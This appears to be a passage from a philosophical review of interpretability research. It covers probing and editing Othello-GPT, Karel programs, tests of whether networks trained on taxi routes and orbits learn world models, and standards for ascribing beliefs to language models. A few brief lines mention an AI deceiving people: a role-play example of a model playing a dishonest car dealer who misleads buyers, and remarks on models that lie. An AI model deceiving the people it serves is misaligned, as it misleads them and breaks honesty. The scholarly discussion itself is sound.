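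An edit that replaces information can also correct a suspected mistake. In the imagined BERT case, researchers would change the state for "waltzes" from verb to noun. If BERT then became more likely to accept the sentence, that would be evidence that the state had misrepresented the word.

Interventions cannot always determine what an internal state represents. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that if removing information about either of two features has the same effect on the output, the experiment cannot show which feature the model was using.

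### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black can play in the empty square, and both white discs turn black. So a disc's colour depends on later moves as well as on who placed it, and whether a move is legal can depend on discs far across the board.

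Li and colleagues trained their network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, such as "E6", and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

The network might have memorised games, so Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. When they tested this copy on all kinds of games, including those that began with C5, it suggested illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. It could not have memorised the C5 games, so Yetman takes the result as evidence against the view that such networks only look up stored sequences.

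Li and colleagues then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates across the network's layers:

| Probe | Random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

If the nonlinear probe had worked out the board itself from a scrambled list of moves, it should also have done well on the network with random weights. It didn't, so training must have made the board much easier to read, though this doesn't show that the network used that information.

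*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that calls out legal Othello moves and has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board. To find out whether the crow relied on the seeds, someone would have to move one and check whether the next call changed.

Li and colleagues did the equivalent by adjusting the internal states until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They repeated this over several layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the original board from unedited information. In the row above, changing the first disc from black to white should make Black's move illegal, unless the move traps discs in another direction.

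The researchers compared the network's top suggestions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, they edited the network's internal state to match boards that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those positions, so the network must have been combining information about the squares according to something like the rules.

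These results meet Harding's second condition. They also give good reason to accept the third, since after an edit the state no longer matches the game so far, and the network suggests moves that would be legal on the edited board. However, the experimenters caused those errors. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a more ordinary case, in which a network usually compares two things correctly but treats two different things as the same and gives the wrong answer. The equivalent test in Othello would be to find one of the network's rare illegal suggestions, correct the board in its internal state, and see whether the mistake goes away.

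### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly, because linear probes performed badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the probes had been using the wrong labels. Black and White take turns, and the same network has to predict moves for both. It tracked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour.

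A linear probe of the same network reached 99.6% accuracy when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", but only 75% when they were "black", "white" and "empty". A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colours of the discs would get about 76%, so the probe trained on the black and white labels had probably learned little about colour.

A little algebra shows why. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is:

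| To move | Disc | Colour | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | yours | white | −1 | 1 |
| White | mine | white | 1 | −1 |
| White | yours | black | −1 | −1 |

A linear probe would need a score am + ct + b that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black rows add up to 2b, so b must be positive, but the scores for the two white rows also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can, because it can combine m and t.

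Once they labeled squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding a direction to its activations. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the direction for "empty", to erase a disc, cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

Researchers can project their own categories onto a model. "Black" and "white" are obvious labels to someone looking at a game board, but a network trained only to predict the next move need not use them. A probe may therefore fail because researchers looked for the wrong feature, even if the network represents the board in other terms.

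The network seems to choose moves using its internal board along with some shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates this board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the game goes on, fewer squares are empty and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the suggested moves as expected, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11.

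### Learning what programs do

Bender and Koller used a thought experiment about Java to ask whether a model trained only on programs could determine what they do. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran a similar test with Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. Their programs used five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

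Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 texts and trained a model from scratch to predict the next token in them. Each text had five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself, which had six to ten commands. They tested the model by giving it pairs of grids it had not seen and having it write a program. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned every input grid into the right output.

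The training texts never showed the grid partway through a program. Jin and Rinard trained probes to read three facts about the robot after each command the model wrote: which way it was facing, how far it was from its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe scored 63%, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82%.

This doesn't yet show that the model tracked the robot. Its internal states might have contained only the starting grids and a record of the commands, which the probe had learned to interpret. So Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to read the new positions from the same internal states. In one version, left and right swapped places. In a harder version, every command did something different. With no obstacles and the robot starting out facing north, "move, turn right,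 move" gives:

| Meaning of the commands | Robot's position | Facing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | one north, one east | east |
| Left and right swapped | one north, one west | west |
| All commands changed | one west | south |

If the model stored only a record of commands, a probe should learn any of these versions about equally well. If the model tracked where the robot really went, the original should be easiest. The scores for the robot's current state were:

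| Probe | Original | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings gave the best results every time, which is evidence that the model had learned something about what the commands do. But the strongest probe scored 82% with the original meanings and 76% with meanings the model could not have learned. The 82% alone is therefore weak evidence about the model, and the six-point difference is better evidence. The drop is small when directions are swapped, partly because a probe can turn the original path into the new one by reflecting it.

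Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model's states contain information about commands it has not yet written, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two commands ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, while guessing no change from the current state scored 75.6%. One command ahead, that guess scored higher than the probe.

They call their experiment an intervention, but they changed the meanings that the probes had to learn and left the model's internal states alone. By Harding's standard, the experiment supports the claim that those states carry information about the meanings, but it doesn't directly test whether the model uses that information. The probes' scores did rise closely in step with the share of correct programs in the second half of training, as we would expect if the model used the information. A better test would be to edit the robot's position in those states and check whether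 the model writes different commands.

Whether the result counts against Bender and Koller depends on the grids, which serve as unit tests. Their concession about unit tests applied only if a developer equipped the model to interpret them, and nobody did that here. The model received the grids as ordinary tokens. Bender and Koller could still count the grids as grounding, but they would then have to accept that plain text can contain grounding. If the grids are just more form, then the model learned something about meaning from form alone.

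The first answer requires them to concede less, because Karel is unusual. Its whole world is a grid of symbols, which, unlike a coconut, can be copied completely into a text.

### A board or a pattern of legal moves

A sceptic might say that the Othello network represents only which lists of moves are legal, not a board. Ruyant similarly argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models in general directly represent a class of appropriate texts, not the world.

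Parts of a model can represent things that the model as a whole may not. A program that predicts ice cream sales could contain a number that stands for the temperature. Similarly, a network that predicts moves in a board game could have internal states that stand for squares on the board.

The probes could identify the owner of nearly every disc, including discs that made no difference to the next move. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the network's states stand only for the moves that are legal now, because many different boards allow the same next moves.

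A more careful sceptic could say that the states represent every way the game could legally continue, rather than the board. If two boards differ in a disc that could still affect play, they also differ in their possible continuations, so interventions cannot show which of the two the states represent. But the two descriptions hardly conflict, because a record of the discs is a compact way of storing what could happen next.

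An Othello position is the same on a wooden board, on a phone or in a printed diagram, so neither description requires the network to represent wooden discs. The network may represent only a structure, which makes the Othello result similar to the case of numbers. The result is good evidence that training on sequences can produce a representation of the process that generated them, but it doesn't show that a network could represent physical things in this way.

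*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) adds that the recovered board applies only to the game the network trained on and lacks the mechanism that generates the moves. The first point is a real limit, but the second is only partly right. Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network which discs each move had turned over, and editing that information changed the suggested moves, so the network had some information about how boards change.

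Ordinary text is also much less informative about the world than a list of moves is about the board. The moves determine the board completely, and all the training games followed the rules, whereas a novel leaves most of its world undescribed and a web page can contain false claims.

### Evidence from larger models

Researchers have looked for something like the Othello board in models trained on ordinary language. They usually give a model a story in which people or things move around, then ask where something is. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion weights can do this, and that they do it better than people when the stories are natural. Earlier work with artificial tasks found reliable tracking only in models with at least 7 billion weights and a lot of extra training on code.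 But correct answers don't show how a model keeps track of where things are.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how models track entities, using descriptions of boxes whose contents change. When asked about one box, the models gathered the relevant earlier information and worked out its contents then. They did not generally keep track of every box as the text went along. This may be because training to predict text does little to encourage computations that may never be needed. A story may never mention a particular box again, whereas almost every prediction in Othello depends on the board.

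A model that works this way can still represent a box's contents. The state that forms after the question may carry the information, guide the answer and sometimes be wrong, which would satisfy Harding's conditions. But a researcher who probed for the contents halfway through the story could miss the representation.

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) tries to recover the situation after each sentence of a story. It distinguishes classifiers that read a single internal state from decoders that combine states from several sentences. The distinction matters because a decoder with access to the whole story might track the situation itself, like a probe that has learned the rules of Othello.

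Researchers have also adapted control tasks to current methods. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took internal states from the written reasoning of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained probes to predict which states would lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Earlier states in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe might have learned only where each state came from. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels, scoring an average of 0.28 higher for Llama and 0.26 higher for Qwen, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These probes can identify states that help a model reach an answer, but further experiments are needed to find out what those states are about.

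## Whether models learn coherent models of the world

A network can have thousands of internal states that each represent something correctly, as the Othello network does with its squares, and still lack a world model. Similarly, someone could memorise the coordinates of every railway station in a country without knowing which stations the lines connect, and so be unable to work out another way home when a line closes.

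A world model is an internal structure that tracks the states of a domain and how they change. A "state" here is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. Researchers can rarely see such a structure whole, so it helps to define it by what it must enable a model to do:

1. Give the same continuations after different histories that lead to the same state.
2. Give different continuations after histories that lead to different states.
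3. Answer new questions about the domain, beyond the predictions it was trained to make.

### Places and dates inside Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's Llama-2 language models represent where places are in the world. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal state at the end of its name. They also trained probes to predict dates, such as the years historical figures died.

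They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. For dates, R² was 0.84 for the deaths of historical figures and 0.75 for news headlines. Nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher.

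Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result: the model might record only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn a latitude and longitude for each country and put both Lyon and Marseille in the middle of France. In that case, the coordinates would come from the probe rather than the model.

To test whether the model represents space or only records which country a place is in, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true position than it put the place itself. Leaving countries out raised the error from 7% to 16%, where chance is 50%. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model represents space, since it might instead record which regions places belong to,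 using regions larger or smaller than countries.

A list of coordinates also works as a map only if the model uses it as one. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in a smaller Llama-2 model that tracked release dates. When they fixed its activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book "was written". So the model uses some information about dates, but this doesn't show that it could use its coordinates to work out, for example, that a direct flight from Lisbon to Rome crosses Spain. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe their findings as ingredients of a world model.

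### Two tests of whether a model tracks states

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for the first two requirements. The tests apply to any domain that is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with finitely many states in which the current state and the next move determine the next state.

Suppose four rooms stand in a row, numbered from left to right. A walker starts in room 1 and can move left (L) or right (R), but not through the end walls:

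| Room | Legal next moves | Legal pairs of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | RL, RR |
| 2 | L, R | LR, RL, RR |
| 3 | L, R | LL, LR, RL |
| 4 | L | LL, LR |

The histories R and RRL both end in room 2, so a model of the walker should accept the same continuations after both. If it accepts RR after only one of them, it fails the compression test on that pair, even if its most probable next move is legal both times.

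The history R ends in room 2, and the history RR ends in room 3. Both rooms allow L and R, so a test that looks one move ahead cannot separate them. A test that looks two moves ahead can, because a further RR is legal from room 2 but hits a wall from room 3. The distinction test checks whether the model's predictions reflect such differences. Recall is the share of real differences that appear in the predictions, and precision is the share of differences in the predictions that are real.

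More formally, let A(q) be the set of legal continuations from state q, let q(h) be the state that history h leads to, and let M(h) be the set of continuations the model accepts after h. In practice, a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it at least some minimum probability. The model recovers the automaton if:

M(h) = A(q(h)) for every history h

A model would meet this condition if, after every history, it accepted all the legal next moves and no others. But a model can suggest a legal move nearly every time and still fall far short of the condition. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

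### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of directions, such as "N" or "SW". The networks never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths through streets with slightly altered lengths, and one on random walks:

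| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, but its compression score was only 0.10. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it usually treated them as if they allowed different continuations.

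The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their software used Manhattan's real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random mistakes alone don't explain the network's map.

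The same weakness appeared when the researchers forced detours by replacing a network's turn, at randomly chosen points, with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they replaced 10% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk network was much more robust, and still completed 51% of its routes with 75% of its turns replaced.

### A good map that the network uses badly

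Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. They argue that it has an accurate map of Manhattan but sometimes fails to track its position on that map.

They found a vector for each intersection and used these vectors to move the taxi without changing its route. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its destination, and a different move would reach the destination from intersection T. They edited the internal state h as follows:

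h′ = h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X)

Here u(T) and u(X) are the vectors for the two intersections. The network then chose the correct move from T in 93% of 200 cases, but in only 8% of cases when the vectors were for random intersections.

They tested for streets by adding an intersection's vector, giving the network a move, and checking which intersection's vector became more active. The correct neighbour came first for 77% of streets and among the top five for 93%. The network also represents the direction of the destination, in what they call a "goal compass". When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had trouble reaching distant destinations.

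The network gets lost because its vectors for thousands of intersections overlap. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the vector for another can become more active and make an illegal turn look legal. This happens mostly when a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that is very rare in training. In the map-drawing test, the start and the destination were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with about 9 in the training data.

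The compression test partly measures how difficult the routes are. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that lead to the same intersection, and in every pair the network's internal states correctly identified that intersection after both histories. But 94 of the pairs still failed the test because the network made errors later, during the continuations.

When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. These gains support their explanation, but many failures remain. The random-walk network has a map but still falls short of the definition of a world model given above.

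With the two networks trained on shortest paths, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the first and 17% in the second, and their probes for streets also did poorly. Both networks had a working goal compass. They seem to have learned which way to head without learning much of the map, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for them.

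More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on six passes through the random walks instead of one. An ordinary network scored 0.65 on compression. A network that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71, and its map had only scattered, mostly local errors. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that predicting several tokens at once raised the compression score, but Teoh and colleagues found no improvement.

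### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The third requirement, answering new questions, is the subject of Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had discovered that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for many other things:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

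Here m₁ and m₂ are two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' next positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet. If it had learned something like Newton's physics, it should have needed few examples, but it predicted the forces poorly. Software that searches for formulas fitted a different law to the network's force predictions in each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same software recovered Newton's law every time when it was given predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

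The original task did not require Newton's law, however. A planet's ellipse, its position and direction of travel along that ellipse, and its orbital period are enough to determine the rest of its orbit. A network that tracked these would meet the first two requirements for a world model of orbits without representing force.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem with the original network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' vectors with an R² of 0.86, too imprecise for working out distances and forces.

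Liu and colleagues trained new networks on coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. What the networks represented then depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

| Earlier positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

There is a simple reason why two positions favour force. Over a short time step Δt:

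next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration comes from the sun's gravity, and a network given only two positions practically has to compute that acceleration. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead, which also gives better long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues read these quantities with probes and did not use interventions to test whether the networks relied on them. Still, their results suggest that the original failure came more from the format of the data and the task than from a general inability of such networks to represent forces.

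### Rules of thumb and unified models

Vafa and colleagues think their orbit network learned a collection of rules of thumb, each good for a particular task. They cite studies of arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues and of Othello by the pseudonymous jylin04 and colleagues, which found "bags of heuristics" inside networks rather than a coherent model.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in their Othello experiments. When they trained networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. In another test, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. This suggests that the networks track what matters for the next move and little else.

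But rules of thumb can together form a complete method. To add 36 and 59, a network could use one rule to find that the answer ends in 5 and another to find that it is in the nineties. Together, these rules give 95. If such rules cover every case and are consistent with each other, it is hard to see what a "unified" model would add, except perhaps simplicity. The important question is whether the rules remain consistent in unfamiliar cases.

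Vafa and colleagues' own results also include some successful transfer. When a network learned a new task, predicting which colour had more discs, prior training on Othello moves raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%. But in a harder test, with an arbitrary label for each board and only 100 examples, the same training made the network no better at giving identical boards the same answer.

The taxi network shows that both kinds of knowledge can coexist. Its vectors for intersections are grouped by which turns are legal there, as one would expect from a rule of thumb, but the vectors within each group also identify particular intersections. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the groups formed before the vectors distinguished individual intersections. The grouping also reduces illegal turns when a network represents the wrong intersection, because a turn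 that is legal there is often legal at the right one too.

### Larger language models

The networks trained on taxi rides, Othello and orbits each learned one kind of sequence from scratch, and the largest taxi network had 1.5 billion weights. Their failures may not carry over to a large language model, whose training text covers the same subject in many forms, including statements of Newton's law. Their successes may not carry over either, because ordinary text, unlike a list of Othello moves, leaves much of the world it describes unspecified.

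Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" both leave the same single arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it scored only 0.21 on this test, which the study calls compression. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B. The scores are based only on the models' answers, so they can't show whether the models failed to track the arrangements or failed to use what they had tracked.

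In a small test in 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's coordinates and ten values of the gravitational force on it, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces, and all three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. The result suggests the models did not recognise when to apply a law they could state, which is also a common difficulty for physics students.

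Other results are more encouraging. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 model became much less accurate after two updates to a situation, while GPT-4o and a larger Llama 3 model remained more accurate over longer series of updates. *From Word to World* (2025) had models predict how simulated environments would respond to actions. When given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in a simulated science laboratory rose from 57% to 73%. In an online shop, where far more could happen, scores levelled off in the mid-50s.

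Researchers have also asked current models to write a world model as a runnable program. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 134 of the programs for games were valid, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. The mismatches were mostly extra structure, and some games may have several reasonable descriptions. Writing a program is a different task from tracking a state internally, so these results are weak evidence of whether the models' activations contain a coherent world model.

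### What incoherent behaviour shows

Models can give incoherent answers for very different reasons. The program that picks columns at random represents nothing about the board. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths represent something narrower than a map of Manhattan, roughly which way to go next on a sensible trip. The network trained on random walks represents the streets themselves, with some errors, and sometimes tracks the current location incorrectly.

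People can have flawed representations too. Someone may think of two avenues as parallel and also remember the corner where they meet. Their mental map is inconsistent, but it must still represent those avenues to be wrong about them. To tell this case from the other two, researchers need to intervene on the network as well as observe its behaviour. If editing its supposed representation of position changes the next turn in the right way, as it did in the random-walk network, then incoherent routes are not evidence that the network represents nothing.

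One network learned to produce almost perfect sequences without recovering the streets behind them, which supports Bender and Koller's warning that fluent output is weak evidence of understanding. It gives less support to their claim that form carries too little information, because the taxi networks improved with more varied routes, more training and a different training objective, none of which gave them any contact with streets. The random-walk network, learning from directions alone, even developed vectors from which a linear probe could predict the latitude and longitude of intersections with an R² of 0.99.

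Piantadosi and Hill can cite that result as an example of a network recovering relations in the world from sequences of symbols. The shortest-path networks give them reason for caution, because two systems can give nearly the same next turns while their internal states are related in very different ways. A holist about conceptual roles, who counts every inference, would have to say that these networks have different concepts of the same intersection. If similar roles are enough for sharing a concept, the compression and distinction scores give a rough measure of how closely each network's roles match the real street plan.

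Even a perfect score would not solve Newman's problem. Another city with the same pattern of streets would produce the same sequences, so passing the tests would not make the network's map a map of Manhattan rather than of that city. On a historical account, the map is about Manhattan because the routes came from there. That account would apply equally to the shortest-path networks, whose tokens also come from Manhattan but whose internal maps are much worse.

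## What it takes for a representation to be a belief

A network can represent the streets of Manhattan, and use that representation to choose turns, without clearly believing anything about Manhattan. To believe something is to take it to be true, and a system can represent something without taking it to be true. For example, a language model might represent the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" while continuing a story about a quiz contestant who thinks so. It might represent the sentence as something people often say. Or it might represent it because a user has asked it to suppose that Sydney is the capital and work out where the embassies would be. In each case, an internal state could meet all of Harding's conditions for representation without being a belief that Sydney is the capital.

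Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude because it is an attitude towards a proposition. Supposing, hoping and doubting are other attitudes one can take to the same proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to read such attitudes from a model's mechanisms, because people use them to explain one another's behavior. A state that becomes active whenever a text mentions Sydney is at most evidence that the model has a concept of Sydney, rather than a belief about it.

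### Three theories of belief

On one theory, a belief is a stored representation whose function is to serve as information about how things are whenever the system reasons or acts, whatever the topic. A supposition has a narrower function, and the system should drop it when the exercise ends. On this theory, evidence for a belief has to come from inside the model. Researchers might find that a state for "Canberra is the capital" guides answers about embassies, flights and parliament, and that editing it changes all of them. It would count against belief if answers to each kind of question relied on a separate memorised phrase, or if the state had the same effects in a geography lesson as in the contestant's story.

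A dispositional theory doesn't require anyone to find such a state. Someone believes that Canberra is Australia's capital if they tend to say so when asked, infer that the parliament is there, and go to Canberra if they want to see it. A model that answers "Canberra" in a quiz but books a flight to Sydney for a user who wants to visit the parliament has only some of these dispositions.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2024) writes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that "belief" applies first of all to creatures that change what they do after finding something out. A person can walk over to a pot and see whether it is full, but a simple chatbot cannot. Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats as developers add images, tools and a real or virtual body. An agent that looks in a folder, finds a file missing and changes its plan already does something like checking the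 pot.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest a way to measure how strongly a model believes something from its tendency to agree. In Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), *Are Language Models Rational?*, the degree of belief in a proposition p is:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability that the model gives to answers such as "yes" and "indeed" after the question "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for answers such as "no". If as(p) is 0.6, ds(p) is 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to evasive answers, the degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues warn that this measure won't work for a model that has learned to lie. It would also give the wrong result in the middle of the quiz story, where "yes" may be the contestant's answer.

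Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour, on the assumption that it is roughly rational. They can therefore ascribe a belief that the system never states. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a model playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer misleads each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know. Shanahan and colleagues use the example to show how someone could expose the deception, but an interpretationist could also use it, because the two conversations make sense together if the dealer knows both facts and wants a high price.

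Ascribing beliefs to a model would be less plausible if those beliefs had to change every time someone reworded a question. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats the stability of a model's outputs as the crucial test, and finds that models' behaviour in games suggests beliefs and desires but does not establish them.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to AI systems. Even a thermostat would seem to have them, since "it thinks the room is cold and wants it warmer" perfectly predicts what it does. An interpretationist can answer that this description adds nothing to "it switches on below 18 degrees", whereas nobody has an equally short description of a chatbot. Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as a believer's, whether or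 not this amounts to real belief.

### Four standards for an internal state

Economists can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. A language model has no use for the dollar, but researchers can read and change every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for beliefs among the model's internal states and propose four standards for belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

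Accuracy requires the state to distinguish true sentences from false ones on subjects the model should know about, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. One probe was right more than 80% of the time on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but only 40% to 60% of the time on common facts once Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. Even a perfect score would not show that the probe had found truth, because researchers can only test sentences they already know to be true or false. Among those, the true sentences are largely the same ones that scientists accept or most Westerners believe, so the probe might have found one of these properties instead.

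Coherence requires the model's verdicts to fit together. A state fails if it counts "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. The standard also covers combinations of sentences joined by words like "and", and degrees of belief, which should roughly obey the laws of probability:

cr(p) + cr(not p) = 1

Researchers can test whether a system's degrees of belief are coherent without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. The weakness of this test is that sentences about an imaginary world can be just as coherent as sentences about the real one.

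Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects. A state fails if the direction that stands for truth in sentences about cities stands for falsehood in sentences about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence of a similar problem, that the direction differs between positive and negative sentences about cities. They want uniformity mainly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs about questions the researchers can't answer. A model could also track truth piecemeal, which would make its beliefs hard to read. Uniformity alone is not enough, because a model could uniformly represent what most Westerners believe.

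Use requires the model to rely on the state as a believer would. Suppose someone who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or the same kind for $75, and the model recommends the $50 one. Researchers then push the state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood. If the model switches to the $75 one "because it is cheaper", that is evidence of use. If nothing changes, the state fails this test. But a model also uses its representation of what the quiz contestant thinks when it writes about the contestant. The right use is hard to specify, because true beliefs help a system deceive people as well as inform them.

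The four standards are much harder to meet together than separately. A state that represents the contestant's opinions would probably fail on accuracy, and a stock of memorised phrases would probably fail on coherence. A state that represents what well-informed people say is harder to rule out, because it could do well on all four. To distinguish it from belief, researchers need cases in which the model has evidence that the experts are wrong. For example, they could give the model a software manual, let it run the program and find that the manual is mistaken, and then see whether it relies on the manual or on what it found.

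### Whether a model's states answer to truth

If someone imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with the imagining just because it is false. If they believe it, the belief is defective, however much confidence it gives them in the kitchen. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that truth is belief's standard of correctness, and argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states with that standard:

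1. A belief is defective if it is false.
2. Predicting text sets only one standard for a model's internal states, which is how much they help to predict the training text.
3. A false state can meet that standard perfectly.
4. Therefore none of the model's states are beliefs.

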